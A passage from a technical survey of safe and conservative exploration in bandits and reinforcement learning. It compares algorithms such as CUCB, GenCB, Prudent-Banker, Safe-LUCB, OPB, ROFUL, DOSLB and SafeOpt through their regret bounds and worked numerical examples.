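A CMDP limits which policies are acceptable even after learning, through a cost that may be unrelated to the reward. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) contrasts this with the conservative constraint, which restricts only the learning algorithm. The best arm earns at least as much as the baseline, so it always satisfies the conservative constraint, however high its cost. In the two-action example, a baseline that always plays the safe action earns 0, so the reward floor is 0 and the learner may play the risky action in every episode.

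The constraint applies to a signed sum and must hold after every round, so the learner cannot fall below the floor and make up the shortfall later. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) adopts a stricter version that requires the expected reward in each round to be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's, so an early surplus cannot offset a later loss either.

### Building a budget and spending it

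Wu and colleagues call the difference between the two sides of the constraint the budget. Each baseline play adds αμ₀ to the budget, and each play of an arm with average reward m changes it by m − (1 − α)μ₀. If μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, a baseline play adds 0.05 and a play of an arm with zero reward subtracts 0.45. The learner therefore needs nine baseline plays before it can risk one play of an arm that might give no reward. After those ten rounds, its total reward is at least 4.5, which is 90 per cent of the 5 it would have received by playing the baseline every round.

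Their algorithm, Conservative UCB (CUCB), applies this arithmetic in every round:

1. Find the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, as the standard UCB algorithm does.
2. Compute the budget that would remain after playing it, using the lower confidence bound for every arm except the baseline.
3. Play the arm if this budget is at least 0. Otherwise play the baseline.

Suppose the only new arm has an average reward of 0.6 and its observed average always equals 0.6. With δ = 0.05 and the simpler of Wu and colleagues' two confidence radii, √(2 ln(s³/δ)/s) after s plays, the algorithm proceeds as follows.

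| Plays of the new arm so far | Its lower confidence bound | Total baseline plays needed before the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 50 | 0 | 459 |
| 200 | 0.17 | 1,145 |
| 400 | 0.28 | 1,394 |
| 640 | 0.34 | 1,468 |
| 2,335 | 0.45 | 0 |

Each of the first 93 plays of the new arm requires nine baseline plays. After that the lower bound rises above 0, and CUCB also applies it to all past plays of the arm, so the recorded debt grows more slowly. The debt peaks after about 640 plays of the new arm, at about round 2,100, and the learner never plays the baseline again. Each of its 1,468 baseline plays adds 0.1 to the regret, for a total of about 147.

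### The regret bound and its two parts

With K arms besides the baseline, Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, CUCB satisfies the constraint in every round and has regret of order

√(KLT) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L is a logarithmic factor. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB. The second is the cost of building the budget, and it grows with T only through L. If the baseline's reward is unknown, the learner estimates it too, and the order of the bound stays the same.

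The proof starts from the last round in which the learner played the baseline. The check failed in that round, so the baseline plays up to then had not covered the recorded debt on the other arms. An arm far below the floor adds little debt, because UCB soon stops proposing it. An arm above the floor adds debt only while its confidence interval is wide, as in the table. The total debt is therefore bounded, and dividing that bound by αμ₀ bounds the number of baseline plays. The constants are loose. For the one-arm example with T = 10,000, the bound is about 73,600 baseline plays, which is more than the number of rounds.

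A simpler method, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, plays only the baseline until the budget covers the worst regret UCB could have over the whole run, then runs UCB without restriction. Its regret is of order √(KT)/(αμ₀), ignoring logarithms. With K = 4, a million rounds and αμ₀ = 0.05, this gives 40,000 for BudgetFirst, compared with 2,000 + 80 for CUCB.

The difference arises because a good learner soon begins to pay for its own exploration. Suppose an ordinary learner has regret of at most G√m after m rounds, for every m. If the best arm beats the baseline by Δ, the learner's total is at least (μ₀ + Δ)m − G√m, so it can fall short of the floor by at most

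G√m − (Δ + αμ₀)m ≤ G²/(4(Δ + αμ₀)).

This shortfall peaks early and then shrinks, so the learner needs at most about G²/(4αμ₀(Δ + αμ₀)) baseline plays, no matter how long it runs. With G = 2 (√K for K = 4 arms), Δ = 0.1 and αμ₀ = 0.05, the bound is 133 plays, and the shortfall peaks after 44 rounds.

*A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) centers its reduction on calculating the necessary and sufficient budget. The same argument covers many kinds of learner, since only the ordinary regret bound changes.

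### What conservatism must cost

Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Suppose an algorithm keeps its expected total reward above (1 − α)μ₀T for all possible average rewards of the other arms. Then in some environment its expected regret is at least the larger of

K/(51.5·αμ₀) and √(KT)/7.2.

The proof assumes normally distributed rewards with variance 1. It also requires the baseline's mean reward μ₀ to be at least max{1/(2√α), 1.8}·√(K/T) away from both 0 and 1. With K = 4, T = 10,000 and α = 0.1, μ₀ must be between about 0.04 and 0.96.

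The lower bound matches CUCB's guarantee up to constants and the factor L. But L is about 76 in this case if δ = 1/T, so the bounds leave a wide range for the best achievable regret. With μ₀ = 0.5, the conservative term exceeds the ordinary one only when α is below about 0.0056, which lets the learner lose at most about 0.56% of the baseline's reward. At α = 0.1, the lower bound gives 1.6 for the conservative term and 28 for the ordinary one.

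The proof uses the constraint only in the last round, so dropping it in earlier rounds cannot improve the worst-case rate. Yang and colleagues strengthen this bound and derive new ones for linear bandits, for reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions, and for low-rank MDPs, whose transition probabilities have a compact factored form. Their method converts a lower bound for ordinary learning into one for conservative learning.

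### Linear rewards

In a linear bandit, each action has a known list of d features, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Playing one action therefore gives information about others. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) adapts the budget check to this setting. Its algorithm, CLUCB, adds up the features of all the exploratory actions so far and the proposed one, then finds the plausible weights that make the total reward smallest. The same weights apply to every action in the sum, whereas CUCB takes the worst case for each arm separately.

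The regret is the sum of the ordinary linear algorithm's regret, which is of order d√T up to logarithms, and the loss from baseline rounds. For a fixed δ, the bound on the number of baseline rounds does not depend on T. It is proportional to d²/(Δ + αr), up to squared logarithms, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best action and the baseline and r is the smallest baseline reward. The constant is large. With d = 5, αr = 0.05, Δ = 0, δ = 0.05 and the noise, weights and features all bounded by 1, the bound is tens of millions of baseline rounds. With the common choice δ = 1/T, the bound again grows logarithmically with T.

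### Conservative exploration in MDPs

In a bandit, playing the baseline always adds to the budget. This can fail in an MDP, because exploration may have led to a state that the baseline would never have reached and from which it does poorly. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore had to decide what the constraint should compare in a single long run without resets. They rejected three candidates:

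- Comparing the policies' long-run average rewards ignores what the learner earns before a policy settles down.
- Comparing the rewards actually received is too strict, since even the optimal policy may violate the constraint through bad luck.
- Averaging over everything the algorithm might have done gives a quantity that the learner cannot estimate from one run.

They settled on the expected reward of the sequence of policies that the learner actually played, with that sequence held fixed. In the episodic setting, the constraint is simply

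R(π₁) + … + R(πₜ) ≥ (1 − α) · t · R(baseline) for every t.

For the single long run, the algorithm CUCRL2 computes an optimistic policy, estimates its reward pessimistically, and plays the baseline instead if that estimate is too low to guarantee the constraint. Its regret is of order √T, the same as without the constraint. However, the bound on the number of baseline steps also grows like √T, while in bandits it is at most logarithmic. The analysis assumes that every policy keeps visiting every state, and the bound depends on the longest time that any policy takes to travel between two states. The paper leaves open whether this is unavoidable.

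In the episodic setting, the bound on baseline plays is again logarithmic in T, but it has a factor of H⁵S²A/(αr(Δ + αr)), where r is now the smallest reward of any state and action, and Δ is the smallest advantage of the optimal policy over the baseline from any state. With 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps per episode, α = 0.1, r = 0.5 and Δ = 1, this factor alone is almost 4 billion episodes, before multiplying by the logarithm.

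### Guarantees on the reward actually received

The constraints so far concern averages and may fail with probability δ. Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, require the reward actually received to stay above (1 − α)μ₀t in every round, with certainty. This avoids the objection of Garcelon and colleagues because the learner can always choose the baseline, whose reward is known and constant.

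The GenCB wrapper works with any standard bandit algorithm. Before each round, it checks whether the constraint would still hold if the next play gave zero reward. If so, the algorithm chooses an arm; otherwise, the learner plays the baseline. The expected regret is that of the wrapped algorithm plus a term that does not grow with T.

GenCB checks received rewards instead of lower confidence bounds, so it can be much less cautious. If the arm in the table gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, GenCB needs only about 22 baseline plays on average, compared with 1,468 for CUCB. This reduction depends on the baseline being nearly free of risk. Du and colleagues can relax the constant baseline reward to a random one within a known range, but if the baseline sometimes gave no reward, the constraint could not be guaranteed with certainty.

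### Baseline protection against an adversary

In an adversarial bandit, the rewards follow no fixed distribution and may be the worst possible sequence. Wu and colleagues apply the same budget check in this setting, with a baseline whose reward is fixed at μ₀. The extra regret rises from order K/(αμ₀) to K/(αμ₀)², ignoring logarithms. For αμ₀ = 0.05, the factor multiplying K is 400 instead of 20. They could not say whether the increase comes from the problem, the algorithm or the proof.

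Later work sets a stricter requirement than keeping a fraction of the baseline's reward. If the baseline earns 0.5 per round, an algorithm allowed to lose 10 per cent of that reward can still lose 50,000 over a million rounds. The additive version requires the expected regret relative to the baseline to stay constant or nearly so. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) builds on a 2015 result by Lattimore, who proved that any algorithm with constant regret to a baseline that always plays the same arm has, in the worst case, regret proportional to T against some other arm. Such an algorithm can try the other arms only so rarely that it may never detect when one of them becomes better.

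*Best of Both Worlds* (2025) avoids this by assuming that the baseline plays every arm with probability at least γ (written δ in the literature). Playing the baseline then gives information about all arms without adding regret against the baseline. The algorithm's regret is at most 1 against the baseline and at most of order √T/γ against the best arm.

The method behind this, phased aggression, mixes the baseline with an ordinary learner whose regret is at most some number G. In the first phase the learner has weight 1/G, so the mixture can lose at most 1 relative to the baseline. When the baseline's estimated loss exceeds the best arm's by more than 2G, the learner must have beaten the baseline by at least G, so the mixture has gained at least 1. The weight then doubles and a new phase starts. In the second phase the mixture can lose at most 2, and it gains at least 2 if the phase ends.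 In the third it can lose at most 4, and so on. After three completed phases the mixture has gained at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 and can lose at most 8 in the fourth, so its net loss is never more than 1.

Delayed feedback can trigger a doubling too early, because losses that have not yet arrived can make the baseline look worse than it is. Prudent-Banker, the algorithm of Hu and colleagues, raises the threshold by an amount proportional to √D/γ, where D is the sum of all delays. Since D is unknown, the algorithm starts from a guess and restarts with a doubled value whenever the observed delays exceed it. The regret to the best arm is of order √(T/γ) + √(D/γ), up to logarithms. If feedback always arrives 100 rounds late, D is 100T and the second term is ten times the first. Hu and colleagues claim constant regret to the baseline even with delays in their abstract, but their theorem gives order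 log D.

Both terms in the regret are necessary. *Best of Both Worlds* proves a lower bound of order √(T/γ) on the regret to the best arm for algorithms with constant regret to the baseline. Prudent-Banker matches this bound up to logarithms when there is no delay. Hu and colleagues show that, for some delays, any algorithm with regret of at most log D to the baseline must have regret of order √(D/γ) to the best arm. Keeping regret to the baseline this low therefore requires more regret to the best arm when the baseline rarely tries some arms. With T = 10,000 and no delay, √(T/γ) is 316 for γ = 0.1 and 3,162 for γ = 0.001.

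*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies actions that are combinations of arms, such as routes made of road segments, when the learner observes each arm's loss separately. If the baseline covers every arm, the learner's regret to the baseline is of order log T without advance knowledge of T, even if the baseline does not use every combination. For example, a baseline that chooses at random between routes {1, 2} and {2, 3} also gives information about {1, 3}. Without this coverage, regret of order log T to the baseline can force regret of order T/log T to the best action.

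### Too little exploration at the start

These methods restrict exploration most at the beginning, when the learner knows least. In the table above, the learner tries the new arm 93 times in the first 930 rounds, while ordinary UCB would have played it in all 930. The new arm is better than the baseline, so the caution prevented no loss. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) isolates this effect by comparing CUCB with an oracle version that checks the constraint with the true averages. In the example, the oracle version would never play the baseline.

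Wu and colleagues acknowledge the problem. In simulations with a baseline reward of 0.5, one arm with a reward of 0.6 and three with a reward of 0.4, they compared CUCB with Lattimore's Unbalanced MOSS, which has to meet the constraint only at the end. Unbalanced MOSS had a significant advantage because it could explore early, but it broke the constraint in the early rounds. The worst-case lower bound does not reflect this difference because it is the same for both kinds of constraint. With α = 0.1, the average regret of CUCB eventually came close to that of unconstrained UCB.

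Garcelon and colleagues found a similar pattern in an inventory problem, where a manager decides each month how many items to order. The baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. Over 70,000 steps and 100 runs, CUCRL2 followed the baseline at first, for longer when α was small, and later explored as freely as the unconstrained algorithm. It satisfied the constraint throughout the first 15,000 steps, while the unconstrained algorithm often broke it, especially for small α. Garcelon and colleagues re-evaluated past policies with new data in every episode to estimate the budget better, but their regret proof does not cover this change.

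Hu and colleagues tested Prudent-Banker on 100 arms over 50,000 rounds, with a baseline that played the best fixed arm about 90 per cent of the time. Prudent-Banker's loss relative to the baseline stayed bounded, and with delays it repeatedly did better than the baseline. A version of CUCB came slightly closer to the best arm, but it was given that arm as its default, and no learner would know the best arm in advance.

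## Bandits with unknown safety constraints

A conservative learner can build up reward and later risk some of it on exploration. A limit on a separate cost in every round does not allow this, because staying below the limit in one round does not let the learner exceed it in another. Such limits are easiest to study in bandits, which are one-step CMDPs, because the learner has no transitions to estimate. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) gives the example of a company that decides which notifications its app sends. The reward depends on how much customers use the app, and the cost on the chance that they tire of the notifications and opt out.

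### Limits on single actions and on mixtures

A per-action limit requires c(a) ≤ b for every action a that the learner plays. This is the step-wise limit with H = 1, so it rules out the fair coin in the two-action example. An expected-cost limit requires Σ π(a) · c(a) ≤ b for the policy π from which the learner draws its action, which is the usual CMDP constraint with H = 1.

A per-action limit can also make learning impossible. Suppose the risky action had a cost of 0.4 instead of 0.75, so that the limit permitted it. The safe action gives no information about the risky one, so the learner could confirm this only by playing the risky action, which, as far as it knows, might break the limit. Pacchiano and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can solve the problem under a per-action limit when the actions are unrelated.

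Linear bandits avoid this obstacle because the learner can use the outcome of one action to estimate the outcomes of others. Here m denotes the number of features of an action, since d is the baseline margin. The learner also needs actions that lie between the safe one and the rest. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore assume that the action set is star-convex around the safe action, meaning it contains the line segment from the safe action to every other action.

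In a simple case, a drug dose x between 0 and 1 has an expected cost of 0.25 + 0.5x. Even if the learner knows only that a full dose costs at most 1, it can be sure that a dose of 0.1 costs at most 0.325. Each small dose also gives information about the cost of larger ones. The best permitted dose is 0.5, which gives the same reward of 0.5 as the fair coin, but every patient has an expected cost of 0.5, whereas the coin exposes half of them to 0.75.

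Learning from small doses is slow, though. If the measurement noise is the same at every dose, estimating the cost of a full dose from doses of 0.1 takes 100 times as many observations as estimating it from full doses. A learner that gives the full dose with probability 0.1, as an expected-cost limit may allow, needs only 10 times as many rounds.

### Safe-LUCB and the safety gap

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) presents Safe-LUCB, an early algorithm for per-action limits. The learner minimises a loss with expected value μ · x for action x, where μ is an unknown vector. It must also keep μ · Bx ≤ b in every round, for a known matrix B and limit b. It observes only the losses, but they are enough to learn μ, which also determines the constrained quantity.

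At the start, the learner knows only that the length of μ is at most some number S. Any action for which Bx has length at most b/S is then safe whatever μ is, and these actions form the known safe set. The algorithm has two phases:

1. For T′ rounds, play random actions from the known safe set, so that the data cover every direction.
2. In every later round, build a confidence set for μ, keep only the actions that satisfy the limit for every μ in the set, and play the one with the lowest plausible loss.

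Ordinary optimistic algorithms need no separate exploration phase, because the best action is always among the candidates and a wide confidence interval leads the learner to try it. When the safety constraint is unknown, the best action may be missing from the set the learner can prove safe. In one simulation by Amani and colleagues, skipping the exploration phase made regret grow much faster.

The length of the first phase depends on the safety gap Δ, which is b minus the expected cost of the best permitted action. After T′ random plays, the errors in the estimated costs are of order 1/√T′. If Δ is positive, the learner can prove the best action safe once the errors are small compared with Δ. This takes a number of rounds proportional to (log T)/Δ², after which regret grows like √T, as in an ordinary linear bandit.

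If Δ is 0, no finite amount of data can prove the best action safe. After T′ rounds of exploration, the learner stops short of that action by about 1/√T′ in every later round, so its regret is about T′ + T/√T′. Choosing T′ of order T^(2/3) minimizes this sum and gives regret of the same order. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, this is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the √T rate.

The constants also matter when the gap is positive. Consider a run of a million rounds with two features, b = 0.5, δ = 0.05, and the length of the longest action, the norm of B, the noise scale and S all equal to 1. The theorem requires about 47,000 exploration rounds if Δ = 0.25, and about 1.2 million, more than the whole run, if Δ = 0.05.

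The learner must also know Δ, or a positive lower bound on it, to choose T′. Otherwise it has to use the longer phase, which gives the T^(2/3) rate. Amani and colleagues propose a variant that estimates a lower bound on Δ while it explores and stops exploring once it has enough data. The variant did better in simulation, but they give no separate regret analysis for it.

The safety gap of the best permitted action, Δ, can be zero even when the learner has a strictly safe baseline, as Zuo and Stradi point out. In the dose example, d = 0.25 but Δ = 0, because the best permitted dose is exactly at the limit. In a convex action set, which Safe-LUCB assumes, Δ is zero whenever the limit excludes a better action. If the best permitted action had some slack, a small step toward the better action would improve the reward and stay within the limit, so that action would not be the best one permitted.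 The √T guarantee therefore covers only problems in which the limit excludes no better action, although the learner does not know this in advance.

### Mixing with the baseline

For expected-cost limits, Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, obtain a √T rate that does not depend on the safety gap. Their learner knows one safe action and its expected cost, b − d. OPB is their algorithm for K unrelated arms and OPLB the version for linear bandits. In every round, the OPB learner does the following:

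1. Add a multiple α of the confidence radius to each arm's estimated reward.
2. Add the confidence radius itself to each arm's estimated cost.
3. Find the mixture of arms with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most b, and draw an arm from it.

The third step is a linear program with one unknown per arm. It always has a solution that uses at most two arms, so the learner can compute it in closed form. With m constraints, some solution uses at most m + 1 arms. OPLB solves a harder problem, which may have no efficient solution method.

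The price of safety follows from a short calculation. Suppose the risky action of the two-action example costs exactly b instead of 0.75, so that always playing it is the best permitted policy and earns 1. The learner knows its cost only up to a width w, so the pessimistic cost is b + w. The baseline costs b − d and earns nothing. If the learner plays the risky action with probability γ, its pessimistic cost is

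γ(b + w) + (1 − γ)(b − d),

which is at most b as long as γ ≤ d/(d + w). The learner therefore plays the risky action with probability d/(d + w) and loses w/(d + w) of reward in that round.

| Width w | Probability of risky, d = 0.25 | Loss, d = 0.25 | Probability of risky, d = 0.05 | Loss, d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/11 | 10/11 |
| 0.05 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 10/11 | 1/11 |

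The loss is large when w is large compared with d. A learner with a small margin therefore needs much more accurate estimates before it can play the risky action freely.

To add up the losses over T rounds, write the loss in one round as

w/(d + w) = d/(d + w) · w/d.

The first factor is the probability of playing the risky action, so each expected play of that action adds w/d to the loss. After n plays the width w is about √(L/n), where L is a logarithmic factor. There are at most T plays, and the sum of 1/√n up to T is at most 2√T, so the total loss is at most 2√(LT)/d.

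The order of the steps in this argument matters because a small d both increases the regret in each round and slows data collection, and a proof that bounds these two effects separately picks up a factor of 1/d from each. Zuo and Stradi use the same identity in multi-step problems, where it improves an earlier bound from order √T/d² to √T/d.

We can work out the whole run by hand if we assume that the learner knows the rewards and that its observed averages equal the true costs. With δ = 0.05, the learner loses about 2,400 over 10,000 rounds when the margin d is 0.25 and about 7,200 when d is 0.05. Over a million rounds, the losses are about 33,000 and 153,000. The ratio of the two losses approaches 5, the ratio of the values of 1/d, only in the longer run, because over 10,000 rounds the loss with the smaller margin is close to the maximum of 1 per round.

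The theorem for OPB gives regret of order √(KT)/d, up to logarithms, while every policy played stays within the limit with high probability. For two arms, d = 0.25 and δ = 0.05, the bound, including its constants, falls below T only after about 190,000 rounds. Pacchiano and colleagues tested the algorithm on four arms with rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and costs of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, averaging over ten runs. The zero-cost arm served as the baseline, so lowering b also lowered d. Regret rose as b fell, and the algorithm stayed within the limit throughout.

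The learner must know in advance that the baseline is safe, but it does not need to know the baseline's cost. It can first play the baseline until it has a reliable estimate of d. When the baseline has low reward, this adds at most a term of order 1/d² to the regret, up to logarithmic factors.

### Why the reward needs extra optimism

The calculation so far assumes the learner knows the rewards. If the rewards are unknown, the usual argument for optimism fails because it requires the best policy to be among the candidates, and pessimistic cost estimates may exclude that policy.

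This can stop learning altogether. Suppose the baseline costs 0.25 and earns 0, the learner knows that action B costs 0.5 and earns 0.5, and an untried action A costs 0.5 and earns 0.8. With b = 0.5, the learner can play A with probability at most 1/3, and the baseline otherwise, because A might cost 1. Even if A earned the maximum reward of 1, this mixture would earn only 1/3, so an ordinary optimistic learner plays B forever and loses 0.3 in every round.

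The remedy is to inflate the reward estimates. Let r₀ be the baseline's reward, r⋆ the best permitted reward and w the confidence width for both the reward and the cost of the best policy. An unlucky cost estimate may be too high by w, and the learner adds another w, so the best policy may appear to cost b + 2w. A mixture that plays it with probability γ = d/(d + 2w) is still a candidate. Its true reward falls short of r⋆ by (1 − γ)(r⋆ − r₀). If the learner adds α times the width to the reward estimate, at least γ(α − 1)w of surplus remains after the worst possible error in that estimate. The surplus covers the shortfall when

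α ≥ 1 + 2(r⋆ − r₀)/d.

The width w cancels, so a single value of α works in every round. Since r⋆ is at most 1, Pacchiano and colleagues use α = 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/d for linear bandits with per-action limits. The 2020 analysis did not use the baseline's reward r₀ and set α = 1 + 2/d for OPB. For d = 0.05, the 2020 formula gives α = 41, while the formula with r₀ gives α = 5 when r₀ = 0.9.

With d = 0.25 and r₀ = 0, α is 9. When the width is 0.4, A has an optimistic reward of 0.8 + 9 · 0.4 = 4.4, which no action can earn. The learner is allowed to play A with probability 0.38. This mixture appears to earn 1.7, so the learner tries it.

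However, the learner also inflates the rewards of bad actions. If A's true reward were 0.4, an ordinary optimistic learner with no cost limit would stop playing it once its confidence width fell below 0.1. The safe learner keeps playing A until the width falls below about 0.014, which takes 49 times as many plays. The factor 1/d in the regret bound accounts for both playing the baseline and this extra exploration. Lower bounds show that some such dependence on the margin is unavoidable.

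The same proof works for per-action limits in star-convex action sets, where the mixture of the best action and the baseline is also an action. The resulting algorithm, LC-LUCB, has regret of order (1 + (1 − r₀)/d) · m√T and runs in polynomial time if the action set consists of finitely many line segments from the baseline. In simulations with ten features, it had lower regret than Safe-LTS, an earlier method based on Thompson sampling, at limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Both algorithms performed worse as the limit fell.

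### Choosing a direction first

An inflation factor that the learner fixes in advance has to cover the worst case. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, avoid it by separating the choice of direction from the choice of how far to go. They study per-action limits with a baseline at the zero action, whose cost is 0, so d = b. In each round, their algorithm, ROFUL, takes three steps:

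1. Find the action with the highest optimistic reward among all actions that might be safe.
2. Shrink this action toward zero until its pessimistic cost is at most b.
3. Play the shrunken action.

Step 1 needs no inflation because, as in OptCMDP, the best permitted action is always among the candidates. The chosen action has an optimistic cost of at most b, so its pessimistic cost is at most b + 2w. Step 2 therefore keeps at least a fraction b/(b + 2w) of the action, and the loss from shrinking decreases as the width w decreases, as in the mixing calculation.

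The same rule solves the example with actions A and B. The learner chooses A because A might be safe and might earn 1, and then plays it with probability 1/3. If A really earns 0.4, the learner drops it when the width falls below 0.1. This takes 1/49 as many plays as with α = 9.

ROFUL and the fixed-factor method have the same proven worst-case rate, of order m√T/b. Which bound is smaller depends on the problem. Suppose the learner knows only that the reward and cost vectors have length at most 1, and the reward vector actually has length 0.5. The common term is then multiplied by 3.75 for ROFUL and 4.5 for the fixed-factor method when b = 0.8, but by 30 and 22 when b = 0.1. The simulations show a similar pattern. Over 30 random problems with b between 0.25 and 1, ROFUL had lower average regret. With b between 0.05 and 0.25, the averages were similar and the fixed-factor method's results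 varied less.

Thinking in directions also helps when one direction is clearly best, meaning that every permitted action in another direction earns at least some known amount g less than the best action. In this case, Hutchinson and colleagues prove that ROFUL chooses a wrong direction in a number of rounds that grows only like log²T. A modified version finds the best direction, keeps to it, and then has to learn only how far along it to go. Its regret is of order m²/(b²g) + √T/b, so the number of features no longer multiplies √T. The √T term remains because the learner still has to locate the limit along the chosen direction. Hutchinson and colleagues also show that the method with a fixed factor has similar guarantees in this case.

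Another of their algorithms, Safe-PE, eliminates directions in phases. If there are only k possible directions and k is much smaller than 2^m, its regret is of order √(mT)/b². Compared with ROFUL's bound, this saves a factor of √m but adds a factor of 1/b. In a simulation with ten directions, ROFUL had lower regret than Safe-PE even though ROFUL's bound is weaker.

### Allowing small violations

If the learner may exceed the limit slightly, it can skip the shrinking step. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, study per-action limits when the permitted region is a polytope, a region with flat sides, some of which the learner does not know. Their DOSLB learner plays the action that looks best among those that might be safe, so it is optimistic about both reward and cost. It needs no safe baseline or margin. Its regret and violation bounds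 both apply to sums of the positive parts.

They prove regret of order log²T and a violation of order √T. If only the part of the excess above ε counts, the violation is also of order log²T, for every fixed ε > 0. The proof relies on the optimistic choice lying at a corner of the estimated region, where at least m constraints hold with equality. Only finitely many sets of constraints can define a corner. Each wrong set produces actions that clearly violate a constraint or clearly earn too little reward, so the learner uses it only while its estimates are too rough to show this.

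Chen and colleagues also prove that, for every algorithm, there is a problem with well-separated corners in which the regret or the violation is at least of order √T. A learner that knew the constraints could achieve regret of order log²T in such a problem. The two-action example shows why. The best mixture lies where the cost equals b, and T rounds of data locate this point only to within about 1/√T. A learner that stays below the point loses reward, and one that goes beyond it violates the constraint. Safe algorithms accept regret of order √T to avoid any violation, while DOSLB accepts violation of order √T to keep regret low.

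The table leaves out logarithms for the algorithms with regret of order √T or more.

| Algorithm | Limit applies to | Required in advance | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-LUCB | Each action | Known safe set, and a lower bound on Δ for the √T rate | √T if Δ > 0, otherwise T^(2/3) | 0 |
| LC-LUCB | Each action | Safe action, star-convex set | m√T/d | 0 |
| ROFUL | Each action | Safe zero action, star-convex set | m√T/d, with d = b | 0 |
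| OPLB | Expected cost | Safe action | m√T/d | 0 |
| OPB | Expected cost | Safe arm | √(KT)/d | 0 |
| DOSLB | Each action | No safe action | log²T | √T |

OptCMDP is also optimistic about both reward and cost. Over a million episodes of the two-action example, its total violation is about 11,700, but only about 600 of that exceeds a per-episode tolerance of 0.05, and almost all of this excess occurs in the first 15,000 episodes. The guarantee for DOSLB likewise bounds the total excess but does not rule out large early violations.

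Chen and colleagues defend this trade-off with the example of a drug trial. The limit is the largest drop in a heart- or liver-function score that doctors consider safe, and a slightly larger drop has nearly the same effect on the patient. The limit also applies to the average drop, so some patients will have a worse reaction even when the average is within it. These arguments support small violations, but they are much weaker for a first group of patients who may receive a dose that causes a drop far beyond the limit.

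They also claim that pessimistic methods would still have regret of order √T if the user allowed a small tolerance. In the two-action example, this is true only of a learner that keeps planning for b. If a pessimistic learner plans for b + 0.05 instead, its width falls below 0.1 after about 1,750 risky plays in a run of a million. From then on, it plays the risky action at least half the time and adds no regret. It never exceeds b by more than 0.05, even at the start. However, it keeps using almost all of the tolerance, so its total violation over the million rounds is more than 40,000, compared with 11,700 for the optimistic learner. Unlike the optimistic learner, it also needs a safe baseline.

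## Safe Bayesian optimisation

The linear bandit methods can predict the cost of an untried dose because they assume that cost changes linearly with the dose, which is not true of many systems. Safe Bayesian optimisation assumes only that similar inputs give similar results. The learner searches for the best input of an unknown function, starting from a few inputs known to be safe, and must never evaluate an input whose safety value is below a floor h. This is the usual cost limit with the signs reversed. The rule applies to every input, so the learner cannot mix a risky input with a safe baseline as OPB does. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), for example, the inputs are the settings of a flight controller, and every setting the learner tries must perform above a minimum level.

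A one-dimensional example shows what such a learner can and cannot find. Let x run from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, let the safety threshold h be 0, and let one function f be both the reward and the safety value. It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 2, falls to −1 at x = 5, rises to 3 at x = 9 and falls to 2 at x = 10, always with a slope of 1 or −1. The inputs from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10 are safe, and those in between are not. The best input is x = 9, but the learner starts with only x = 1 known to be safe.

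### Confidence bounds from a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel k(x,x′) sets how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated, and a common choice is exp(−(x − x′)²/(2s²)), where s is the length scale. Given noisy observations, the model returns a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every input. Suppose the learner has observed a single value of 1, with noise variance 0.01. A tenth of a length scale away from that observation, the mean is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.14. One length scale away, they are 0.60 and 0.80. Three length scales away, they are about 0 and 1, as if there were no data.

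The safety argument needs an interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) that contains the true f at all inputs and all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Since f is a fixed function and not a random draw from the model, the standard deviation alone does not guarantee this. The proofs assume that f has a bounded norm in the function space that belongs to the kernel. The norm is large for functions that take large values or vary quickly relative to the length scale. With this kernel, it is never smaller than the largest absolute value of f. If B bounds the norm and R the scale of the noise, a valid multiplier is

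β = B + R√(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

The information gain γₜ is the most that t observations can reveal about f under the model. For a single input observed t times with noise variance v, it is ½ ln(1 + t/v). For n unrelated inputs, it is (n/2) · ln(1 + t/(nv)). With t = 100 and v = 0.01, that gives 4.6 for one input and 231 for a hundred unrelated ones. A smooth kernel correlates the values of f at neighbouring inputs, so its information gain lies between these values, and the learner can search a large grid without having to learn about each point separately.

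### SafeOpt step by step

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced the problem and the SafeOpt algorithm. Besides the norm bound, SafeOpt needs a Lipschitz constant L, which is an upper limit on how fast f can change per unit of distance. In the example, L = 1. In every round, the learner does the following:

1. It updates the interval from ℓ(x) to u(x) at each input and intersects it with all earlier ones, so intervals never widen.
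2. It certifies as safe every x′ for which some already certified x has ℓ(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h.
3. It lists the possible maximisers, which are the certified inputs whose u(x) is at least the highest ℓ in the certified set.
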